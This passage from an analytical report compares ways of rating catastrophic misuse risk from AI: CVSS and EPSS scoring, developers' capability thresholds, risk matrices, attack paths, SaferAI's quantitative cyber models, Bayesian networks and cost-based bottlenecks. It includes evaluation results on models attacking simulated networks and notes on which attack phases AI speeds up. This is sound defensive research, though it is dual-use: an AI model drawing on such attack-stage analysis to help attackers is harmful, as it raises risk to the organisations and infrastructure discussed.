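FIRST's user guide states that base scores measure severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". The specification excludes several considerations from the scoring system, including the number of customers affected, the money lost and any threat to life or property, and advises organisations to weigh these separately when they decide what to repair.

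FIRST also urges users to adjust the base score to their own circumstances. Without an adjustment, the calculation assumes that attackers already have a working exploit, although only 3 to 5% of listed flaws have a known one, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. In the guide's example, a flaw that lets a remote attacker take complete control of a network device scores 9.3. The score falls to 8.7 if the device is behind a firewall, and to 7.7 if an intrusion prevention system also protects it.

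These adjustments bring in a little information about the attacker's route, because the firewall matters only for someone coming from outside. But the adjusted score still describes one flaw on one device. An attacker who controls another machine behind the same firewall has already passed it, so the lower score would be misleading.

The claim that scoring is repeatable needs qualification too, because people assign the ratings. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), by Wunder and colleagues, examined how CVSS users rate common types of flaw. Martinuz and Ceravolo cite it as evidence that different evaluators rate the same flaws inconsistently under version 3.1. They also describe a flaw published on December 19, 2025. After a week, it had a score of 9.9 from an outside organisation. After a month, their rules for choosing between sources selected the NVD's own rating of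 8.8. This dropped the flaw from a list of the most severe 5%, and on March 11, 2026 the US government added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

### What AI developers' capability thresholds do

AI companies use a much coarser form of severity rating. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability, and a company commits to stronger safeguards if it finds that ability in one of its models. At the Seoul summit, companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

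In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) write that the main developers track three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that automate AI research. They compare the wording on cyberattacks in three companies' frameworks.

| Framework | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The model gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
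| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), High level | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), Critical level | Without human help, the model finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
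| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold and the required safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models for cyberattack abilities, but Anterola and colleagues note that the policy no longer commits the company to particular safeguards if a model has them.

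Of the other two companies, Google DeepMind bases its threshold on the harm that would result, compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI bases its thresholds on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, even though the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm.

OpenAI's reference to bottlenecks makes its High level a little more like path analysis. But although a developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, the threshold does not show which of refusals, monitoring or restricted access would block the most attack paths. Two models could cross the same threshold by helping with different steps, and they might need different safeguards.

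A general-purpose model can assist with so many activities that its developer could not graph every misuse before release. If the developer describes a few intolerable abilities, it at least knows what to look for, and it commits to act before it knows which model will have those abilities or how much money is at stake.

### Grids of severity and likelihood

Some analysts add likelihood without estimating an exact probability. They use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of severity along one side and bands of likelihood along the other, in which each cell has a risk level such as "moderate" or "high".

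Wisakanto and colleagues use bands like these in a framework that adapts the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment to AI. As Jackson and colleagues (who include Wisakanto) describe it, assessors begin with four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it can access or act on, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each aspect could lead to harm, then work backwards from the harm to the features that would make it possible. They also consider whether any aspect is a bottleneck. Standard descriptions help different assessors assign the same bands, and the assessors record their assumptions and uncertainties. A report card then combines the results.

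This goes well beyond scoring severity, because the assessors have to think through pathways before they choose a band. But the result is still a level of risk, with the same drawback as the one-word estimates that the EU's Code of Practice permits.

Wide bands also hide large differences. Suppose one cell covers dangers with a 1 to 10% chance of happening and a toll of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. A danger at the bottom of both ranges would cause 10 deaths on average, and one at the top would cause 1,000, yet both get the same rating. Neighbouring cells can also rank dangers in the wrong order. An 11% chance of 1,100 deaths falls in a higher likelihood band than a 9% chance of 9,000 deaths, and in the same severity band, so it can be rated as the greater danger even though it would cause 121 deaths on average rather than 810.

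A matrix is still useful when the best estimate is a range as wide as 1 to 10%, because an exact figure would overstate what anyone knows.

### Many steps, one catastrophe

Path analysts object that severity cannot help a defender choose among steps that lead to the same outcome. All six paths in the burglary end with the same money stolen, so scoring the outcome gives the front door, the corridor and the combination equal importance. Likewise, every step towards a particular pandemic gets the same score because the death toll is the same, so the score doesn't help an official who can block only one step decide which to block.

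Scoring each weakness separately, as CVSS does, breaks the tie but may rank the weaknesses in the wrong order. In the patent by Albanese and colleagues, the exploit that every route needs works only for someone who already has an account on the target machine. CVSS gives its highest scores to flaws that require no account, so this requirement lowers the exploit's score. Depending on the other ratings, it could rank below flaws used in only one route. The same problem arises when an attacker needs two moderate flaws together, since neither looks urgent alone.

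People who favour severity scoring can reply to this objection that scores are meant for ranking dangers, and that choosing safeguards comes later. A government that has to divide its attention between engineered pandemics, attacks on the power grid and fraud needs some way to decide which to study first, and drawing a detailed attack graph for each would be a poor use of time. FIRST treats the base score as one input to decisions about repairs, which is consistent with this reply.

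People often use severity scores to decide what to do. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) quotes a US government protocol that advises organisations to use CVSS base scores to help prioritise repairs. This makes some sense because a software flaw usually has its own patch, so ranking the flaws also ranks the repairs.

In catastrophic misuse, dangers and safeguards rarely match one to one. Disease surveillance helps against many pathogens, and defending against a single pathogen can require surveillance, checks on laboratory customers and stockpiles of protective equipment. A ranking of dangers therefore can't be used directly as a ranking of safeguards. The next dollar should not always go to the worst danger either, since a cheap measure that halves the chance of a smaller disaster may save more lives than an expensive one that barely affects the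 largest.

The reply therefore works for choosing which dangers to focus on but not for choosing safeguards, and the two methods can be used in sequence. Matsuoka's analysis of compromised AI agents in effect does this. It starts with a judgement of severity, choosing lasting damage at a very large scale, and only then looks for the steps that every route to that damage shares.

### Tests against real attacks

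Researchers have checked severity scores against what attackers do with software flaws in ordinary computer networks, where thousands of cases are on record. These tests do not cover biological weapons or attacks meant to kill on a very large scale.

Allodi and Massacci used a case-control design, the method that helped link smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Their cases were 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen in real viruses and attacks. They drew random samples of flaws from larger lists, matching the samples to the cases by the kind of damage the flaws allowed, and repeated the sampling 400 times. If severity predicts attacks, high-scoring flaws in these samples should appear in Symantec's records much more often than low-scoring ones.

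In the samples from the NVD, attackers had exploited 5% of the flaws with a medium or high score (roughly 6 and above) and 1.4% of those with a low score. Allodi and Massacci call the benefit of repairing flaws by score alone negligible, because the difference is only about 3.5 percentage points. Of the exploited flaws, 92% had a medium or high score, but so did about three quarters of the unexploited ones.

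CVSS looks better when judged by the ratio of exploitation rates than by the difference between them. A flaw with a medium or high score was more than three times as likely to be exploited as one with a low score, but the absolute difference is small, mainly because attackers use so few flaws. A defender who can repair every flaw scored medium or high would miss few of the exploited ones, but if they can repair only a tenth of those flaws, CVSS gives them almost no help in choosing which tenth.

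Other evidence did better. About three quarters of the flaws included in exploit kits, ready-made attack tools that criminals buy and sell, also appeared in Symantec's records. Public demonstration code was a weaker sign than inclusion in a kit. Allodi and Massacci changed some figures for the journal version, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

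Severity did appear to influence attackers. About 84% of exploited flaws that were moderately difficult to use had a high impact, compared with about 25% of all moderately difficult flaws in the NVD. Allodi and Massacci suggest that attackers make the extra effort only when the reward justifies it. When a flaw was easy to use, its impact made little difference to whether attackers exploited it.

The study is weakest on catastrophic misuse. A general antivirus company is less likely to notice an attack aimed at one particular target, and Allodi and Massacci warn against extending their conclusions to such attacks. Though critical of severity scoring, they also offer a precautionary argument for it. They say even demonstration code is a problem for a nuclear power plant, because a software crash there could lead to a national emergency.

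### Severity against predicted exploitation

FIRST also publishes a newer system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which gives each flaw a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit it within the next 30 days. Martinuz and Ceravolo compared EPSS rankings with those of CVSS.

They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication, so that neither system could benefit from later information. They assumed an organisation could examine only 5% of the flaws, and took the top 5% from each ranking. A flaw counted as a success if the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities within the following 180 days. The catalogue may omit some flaws that attackers exploit.

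| | Published March 17 to December 31, 2025 | Published January 1 to March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the comparison | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws an organisation could examine | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to the catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, in the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| Of these, in the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, in neither list | 21 | 6 |

Picking 5% at random would have found about two of the 40 flaws in 2025 and fewer than one of the 11 in early 2026, so both systems beat chance. EPSS was clearly better in 2025. The 2026 results are too close to show which system was better, and Martinuz and Ceravolo decline to draw a general conclusion from either period. In each period, more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were on neither list.

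In 2025, 3,743 flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8, but only 1,678 of them fit in the list, where they took up 87% of the places. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places in order of publication. Depending on which of the tied flaws were chosen, the list would have produced three to nine successes, all fewer than the 16 from EPSS. In 2026 the range was one to five, and EPSS had three.

In 2026, the list also filled up before tie-breaking reached any flaw published after February 11. It therefore left out a flaw published on March 11 with a score of 9.8, which the agency later added to the catalogue. EPSS hardly has this problem because its scores have much finer steps.

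The results also depended on who assigned the scores. Most of the CVSS scores came from organisations other than the NVD, and when Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded those scores, CVSS's successes fell from five to one in 2025 and from four to none in 2026. This is further evidence that severity scores from different sources are not interchangeable.

The study shows that a severity ranking can fail to separate items when a limited budget forces a choice among them. The problem could be worse for catastrophic misuse, because if a rating scale puts every mass-casualty attack in the top category, the choice among them depends entirely on some other rule.

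EPSS estimates a probability for each flaw separately, without analysing paths, so it too can rank a flaw that leads nowhere important above one that every route to the database requires. The two studies do not compare attack graphs with severity scores. Ngo's criticism of tools that rank connections one at a time supports using graphs, but it concerns Active Directory networks.

Likelihood scores would also be difficult to check for catastrophic misuse, because there is no data comparable to the 51 later catalogue entries that Martinuz and Ceravolo could use. Jackson and colleagues see another obstacle in cybersecurity frameworks, including CVSS, which are designed for human attackers with fairly stable abilities and cannot be used to trace how a new AI capability would open a particular route. Developers of a newer system, the AI Vulnerabilities Scoring System, have begun to adapt severity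 scoring to AI.

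## The case for measuring each step by probability or cost

Attack path analysts criticise severity scores for rating every step towards the same disaster equally, but cuts can also leave steps tied. If an attacker must complete a single chain of steps, blocking any one of them stops the attack. Each step is then a minimal cut set by itself, and the diagram gives no reason to prefer one over another. The six single cuts in Matsuoka's analysis of compromised AI agents were tied in this way.

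Analysts can break such ties by giving each step a probability or a cost. They can then also compare safeguards that only lower an attacker's chances, which a diagram cannot represent if it treats every step as either open or closed.

### Multiplying along a path

As an invented example, suppose an attack has three steps, and 50% of attempts complete the first, 20% of those complete the second, and 80% of those complete the third. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8%. This calculation, called the product rule, requires conditional probabilities, so each figure must be the chance of completing a step after completing all the earlier ones.

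If ten groups each try five times a year, each attempt has an 8% chance of success, and each success does $2 million of damage, the expected loss is 10 × 5 × 0.08 × $2 million, or $8 million a year. A defender can then compare two safeguards in dollars.

| Safeguards in place | Cost per year | Chance of success per attempt | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 8% | $8 million |
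| A, which cuts the first step from 50% to 25% | $1 million | 4% | $4 million |
| B, which cuts the third step from 80% to 60% | $0.2 million | 6% | $6 million |
| A and B | $1.2 million | 3% | $3 million |

B prevents $10 of damage for every dollar spent and A prevents $4, so a defender with little money buys B first. Once B is in place, A prevents only $3 million of further damage, because some of the attacks it stops would have failed at the third step anyway. A diagram of the same attack would show only that A and B both act on steps the attacker cannot avoid.

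A safeguard's effect depends on the proportion by which it lowers a step's probability, however hard the step was to begin with. Halving the probability of any step halves the total, so cutting the second step, the hardest for the attacker, from 20% to 10% prevents as much damage as cutting the third from 80% to 40%.

The diagram is still necessary when the attacker has alternatives. Suppose there are two independent ways to complete the second step, with chances of 20% and 10%, and the attacker can try both. The chance that at least one works is 0.2 + 0.1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.28. A safeguard that completely blocks the better method still leaves a 10% chance, which an analyst who had not drawn the other method would miss.

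### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, where Papadatos works, published two papers in December 2025 that apply this kind of calculation to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

The researchers first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. They kept nine of the 560 combinations their categories allow. They favoured attacks that were common in the past, dropped unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two concern sabotage of critical infrastructure, one at a small facility and one at a large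 one.

Next they divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success causes. Multiplying these gives the expected yearly loss in dollars. To estimate the probability of success, they split the attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour under 14 headings such as Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Exfiltration. They include a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, and they multiply the conditional probabilities of success.

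They split some tactics further into techniques, joined by AND or OR as in an attack tree. They also add a third join, CHOICE, for cases where any technique would be enough but the attacker can try only one, perhaps because a failed attempt would raise the alarm. With the invented figures above, an attacker limited to one method would have at best a 20% chance of succeeding at the second step, rather than 28%.

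The third step is to estimate a baseline value for each factor, assuming attackers get no significant help from AI. Most of the figures come from reports by security companies, government agencies and the police from the past two or three years, and one specialist reviews each model. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though this was a single test.

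The researchers then measure an AI model's capability with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers rank the tasks in each by difficulty and select five.

In the fifth step, experts estimate how AI changes each factor. For each of the five tasks, they estimate the probability that attackers would complete a given step of the attack with full use of an AI model that can solve that task but nothing harder. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.

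This takes a lot of work. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, has ten factors, so each expert made 50 estimates in each round. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instead had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked its figures for implausible values.

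The last step combines the estimates through Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses, which shows both the average the experts expect and how uncertain they are.

### Why SaferAI did not map a network

SaferAI could have drawn an attack tree for one typical network and treated it as representative of all similar targets. Murray and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting this:

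1. A single network could not capture the different effects that AI would have across many kinds of network.
2. Data on the success of attacks is scarce for any particular network design.
3. Experts might have to estimate an impossible number of probabilities, and a model with so many dependencies between them could end up fitting quirks in the data.

These are good reasons for a group that wants to estimate the risk to thousands of organisations at once. They matter less to a company defending its own network, because its graph only has to represent that network. Software can also build much of the graph from the company's records, as it does for Active Directory.

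The methodology paper adds that large attack graphs become unwieldy and that attack graphs often depend on strong assumptions of independence. Murray and colleagues still use fragments of trees inside their larger model. They also give an argument for keeping steps broad. An expert who judges whether a state's hackers would gain Initial Access can allow for methods that nobody has listed, while a detailed list of methods will inevitably leave some out. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also imagine different attacks, so multiplying their answers together might give a probability that matches no possible attack. But broad questions force experts to weigh many things at once, and the answers show less about which part of an attack to defend.

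The broad approach therefore reduces the problem of missing routes by relying on experts to account for them. It also loses the purpose of an attack graph, which is to show alternative routes. Each of the nine models has one path, and the attacker must complete every tactic on it, so every tactic is a chokepoint by construction. If a company blocks one method of Initial Access, the model cannot show which other methods remain, so an expert has to imagine them and adjust the probability.

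### What the nine models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected loss. Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase relative to its baseline. Across all nine scenarios, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The researchers chose scenarios where they expected AI to help, so the result of seven out of nine does not show how often AI helps attackers in general.

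The two exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the expected loss fell. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also suspect that part of the decrease comes from how the simulated experts described their uncertainty.

AI can appear to reduce damage even when a simulated expert expects it to cause more. For quantities such as damage, the researchers use a curve whose average is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the ends of the range. Suppose, using invented figures, that the baseline damage is most likely $20 million but could be anywhere from $10 million to $90 million. The average is then $30 million. If a simulated expert decides that AI raises the most likely value to $22 million, but gives a narrower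 range of $15 million to $29 million, the average falls to $22 million.

None of the four factors drove the increases in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues name Execution, Impact and Initial Access in their summary as the attack steps, or tactics, where AI helps most, and add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation in their detailed results. These effects also varied a lot between scenarios, and in some the estimated chance of success at Initial Access went down.

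The results for infrastructure are mixed. As AI improves from its October 2025 level to solving every task in both benchmarks, the number of attackers who target large facilities rises relative to the number who target small ones, which might mean that AI lets attackers choose bigger targets. But the number of successful attacks per year rises less at large facilities than at small ones. All of these figures come from simulated experts, who also judged that AI in 2025 could not yet meaningfully help with the sophisticated exploits needed to attack a large facility.

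Murray and colleagues hope their models will help defenders decide where to spend money, but the models do not yet include the safeguards a defender would choose between. The researchers hold defences constant while attackers adopt AI, and they assume attackers have unrestricted use of the AI model because people can still get around developers' safeguards. They suggest adding the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted use, so that the same method could estimate the value of refusals or of restricting access to vetted users.

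The step where AI helps attackers most is not necessarily the best one to defend. In the three-step example, AI might double the chance of completing the second step and leave the third unchanged. Safeguard B, which acts on the third step, would still cut the total by a quarter and might be the best purchase.

### How far the estimators agreed

The nine human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Their probability estimates were closer together and did not spread out in the same way. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit.

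Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they all had the same information. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance from the average, where 1 would mean that the two rose in step. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were confident even when nearly everyone else disagreed with them. One expert gave a figure for a factor with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

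The researchers could compare humans with simulated experts only in the scenario about ransomware attacks on small companies. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the simulation multiplied the estimates together, the humans' figure for how much AI increases the total risk was sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

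A tenfold gap makes the totals useless for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The gap matters less for some comparisons between safeguards. If two safeguards in the same scenario each only make one step harder, neither changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage per attack. These three factors cancel out, so the ranking depends on probabilities, on which the estimators mostly agreed.

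The quantities do not cancel out for measures that deter attackers or limit the damage, such as backups, or when an official has to choose between protecting power stations and protecting hospitals. The estimates are weakest for these choices, which are important in preventing catastrophic misuse. The damage per attack is especially hard to estimate because a few rare disasters may account for much of the expected harm. The researchers asked experts about the uncertainty in the average, not about extreme cases, and expect this to produce an underestimate where such disasters are possible. They also measure all harm in dollars, although they recognise that attacks on infrastructure can kill people.

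### What AI models have done since October 2025

Murray and colleagues use "state of the art" to mean AI that can solve about 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Models have since become much better at attacking simulated networks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. The Last Ones, a range that simulates a corporate network, requires 32 steps. In results from May 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges, so, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK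 cyber evaluation* notes, the recent gains are not limited to one family of models.

AISI also measures the length of the security tasks, in human expert time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not say whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

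The product rule helps explain how such jumps can happen. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry any of them, it would finish the whole attack about 3% of the time. With a 98.4% chance at each step, it would finish about 60% of the time. A small improvement in reliability at each step can turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that usually does. In practice a model can retry a step that fails, so these percentages are only an illustration.

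Completing a range is still easier than attacking a well-defended organisation. AISI's ranges are small networks, and the model starts with access to the network, so the tests do not measure Initial Access, one of the tactics where AI helps most according to SaferAI's models. AISI acknowledges that the ranges also have no staff or software defending them and that a model faces no penalty for setting off alerts.

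Two larger collections of test networks support this more cautious view. *AgentCyberRange*, published in June 2026, found that leading systems could complete a substantial share of realistic attack tasks but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". *RangeFactory* (2026) tested models on 1,148 simulated networks with 287 different chains of attack, and found them much better at breaking into a first machine than at continuing through several separate parts of a network.

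Developers have released stronger models since these tests, but not every attacker can use the best models freely. SaferAI's assumption of unrestricted use fits open-weight models best, because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's monitoring. In July 2026, a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3 performed well below the newest frontier models at writing exploits and on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 was a leading Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights.

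SaferAI's estimates for October 2025 therefore probably understate how much the best models could help attackers now. The researchers designed their method so that, as benchmark scores rise, it switches to other estimates the experts have already made. The estimates for AI that solves every task in both benchmarks may be a better guide to current models, but the human experts were least certain about those.

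### Safeguards inside the network

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain events in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. SaferAI's models have this form, but almost all their events are attackers' actions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, proposes adding defences to the graph. Its phishing example has nodes for the attacker's side, such as how well AI writes and how credible the message is, and for the defender's side, such as email filtering. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

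The Berkeley paper gives no real estimate of this risk, so the following numbers are again invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a company's filter is good with a probability of 70% and poor with a probability of 30%, and 60% of malicious messages are convincing. The network also needs the chance that an employee opens the message in each of the four possible combinations:

| | Convincing message | Unconvincing message |
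|---|---|---|
| Good filter | 5% | 1% |
| Poor filter | 30% | 10% |

Weighting each cell by the probability of its combination gives a total chance of 9.0%. An analyst can then fix the value of one node and recalculate. If the filter were certain to be good, the chance would fall to 3.4%. If another safeguard, such as an AI model's refusal to write these messages, made every message unconvincing, the chance would fall to 3.7%. Both measures together would reduce it to 1.0%. If AI made every message convincing while the filter stayed as uncertain as before, the chance would rise to 12.5%.

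This shows which defensive measure would reduce the risk most, one of the questions Jackson and colleagues want such networks to answer. They call changing one input at a time sensitivity analysis, and it can also show which AI capability would be most dangerous if it suddenly improved. The network can also be run backwards. In the invented example, learning that an employee has opened a malicious email raises the probability that the filter was poor from 30% to 73%.

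Some of the data for such a network already exists. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people clicked on 54% of phishing messages that an AI system had researched and written, the same rate as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model used for defence detected 97.25% of phishing messages without wrongly flagging any legitimate ones. The first result could inform an attack node in the network, and the second a defence node. An analyst who used only the first would greatly overstate the danger to a company with a good AI filter.

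Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to several alternatives. They argue that fault trees have a fixed structure that is hard to update as AI systems change, and that Monte Carlo simulation usually needs historical data. But SaferAI runs its simulations without historical data, which is missing, by using expert estimates instead. The more important advantage of Bayesian networks is that analysts can add new evidence one node at a time. They can treat an expert's estimate as a small sample of data, using a larger sample for a more confident estimate, and real observations then gradually outweigh it.

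Engineers have used Bayesian networks for other dangers with few precedents, including ship collisions and chain reactions of accidents in chemical plants. The researchers still expect the first networks for AI to be fairly small and to answer narrow questions. Somebody has to keep each network up to date, experts often disagree about threats that have not yet appeared, and security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address. The researchers built a few toy networks and concluded that enough published information exists to fill them, but that extracting and combining it would take a lot of work. They leave validating such a network to future research.

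A defender also needs to know what each measure costs. In the example network, the good filter ranks slightly above the refusals, but the order reverses if the filter costs ten times as much. The company that would pay for the refusals is not the one that receives the emails.

### Counting the attacker's costs

Google DeepMind's method, published in March 2025, assigns each step a cost rather than a probability. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could drastically reduce the cost of stages that used to require money, time or rare skill. Those costs have kept many attackers from carrying out sophisticated attacks.

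The researchers started from more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries. From these and other records of attacks, they selected seven representative types, including phishing, malware and attacks that use previously unknown flaws. They compare these to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Tracking the cost of the same seven types over time would show whether AI was making attacks cheaper.

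Each attack in the basket has up to seven phases: Reconnaissance, Weaponization, Delivery, Exploitation, Installation, Command and Control, and Actions on Objectives. To find out which phases are expensive, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to study thirteen major attacks from 2010 to 2023. Two of these, Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, were attacks on critical infrastructure. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounts for at least 10% of the total cost.

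| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on Objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and Control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

One attack can change these figures considerably. Without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, the average share for Actions on Objectives falls from 17.6% to 11.0%, and its average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The survey also covers only successful attacks, so it leaves out what attackers spend on failed ones.

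The researchers then tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It did best at operational security, or avoiding detection, succeeding in 40% of attempts, followed by malware development at 30%, information gathering at 11% and exploiting flaws at 6%. The researchers concluded that the model would mostly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them fundamentally new abilities. Results from AISI's cyber ranges show that this conclusion is now out of date.

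Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that defenders strengthen their defences at the phases of an attack where AI is likely to help the attacker and existing protection is thin. They draw particular attention to evasion and to persistence, or staying in a network after breaking in, because existing tests of AI models had concentrated on finding and exploiting flaws. They also suggest that defenders practise against simulated attackers who use AI in the ways seen in real incidents, and judge a defence by how much it adds to the attacker's costs.

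But the cost survey and the test results suggest different priorities. According to the researchers, the model's skill at avoiding detection matters mainly in Installation and in Command and Control, the two cheapest phases in the survey. Even if AI made both phases free, the average attack would become less than 10% cheaper, whereas halving the cost of Weaponization alone would save the attacker 18%. Their advice may still be sound, because avoiding detection raises the attacker's chance of success, which the cost calculation does not include.

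Costs add up along a path, whereas probabilities multiply, so the two methods can rank the same safeguards differently. Suppose an attack has one step that costs $100,000 and another that costs $10,000, and a safeguard can double the cost of either. Doubling the first adds $100,000 to the attacker's total cost, while doubling the second adds only $10,000. If each safeguard instead halved the chance of completing its step, both would reduce the attack's overall chance of success equally. The cost method fits attackers with a limited budget, and the probability method fits attackers who will try whatever the expense.

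In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues defend probabilities because they are always clearly defined, while a cost requires the analyst to convert time, money and knowledge into a single unit. They account for cost when estimating how many attempts attackers make, and they concede that cost gives a simpler idea of uplift. Some AI developers have used cost in their own thresholds. Magic, which builds AI for programming, includes in its threshold a tenfold drop in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

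### A bottleneck is not a chokepoint

Rodriguez and colleagues describe a bottleneck as a phase that gives the defender a better opportunity to disrupt the attack. This is true only if the attacker has no other way forward. The thief does have one, because he can steal the combination instead of drilling the vault. A list of bottlenecks would also leave out the corridor, the building's only chokepoint, because walking through it takes the thief no effort.

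Bottlenecks are more useful than chokepoints for predicting what AI will change. If a cheap new tool made drilling quick and silent, thieves without the combination would have a realistic way into the vault for the first time. The floor plan would look the same because it already included drilling, so an analyst who looked only for chokepoints would miss the increased danger. Detecting it would require a record of costs or probabilities.

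The survey of thirteen attacks shows why the step that takes the most resources on average is a poor guide to where to put a safeguard. Weaponization took the most resources overall, but it took less than 10% in four of the attacks. Doubling the resources needed for weaponization would have raised the total for each of those four by less than 10%.

Phases such as Reconnaissance can look like chokepoints partly because they are defined so broadly that nearly every attack includes them. Reconnaissance covers everything from reading a company's website to scanning its network, and no single safeguard blocks all of it. The same applies to the tactics in SaferAI's models. An analyst can make a chokepoint appear in a model by giving many different actions one name, but it helps a defender only if some measure acts on all of them.

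## Biological attacks: one chokepoint or many layers

Some biosecurity specialists believe that the attack paths to an engineered pandemic have a chokepoint, the purchase of synthetic DNA. Laboratories send a company the genetic sequence they want, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. If nearly every path includes such an order, a check on orders would act on nearly every path. Other specialists support these checks but expect some attackers to get past any single measure, so they want several layers of defence.

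### Why the DNA supply might be a chokepoint

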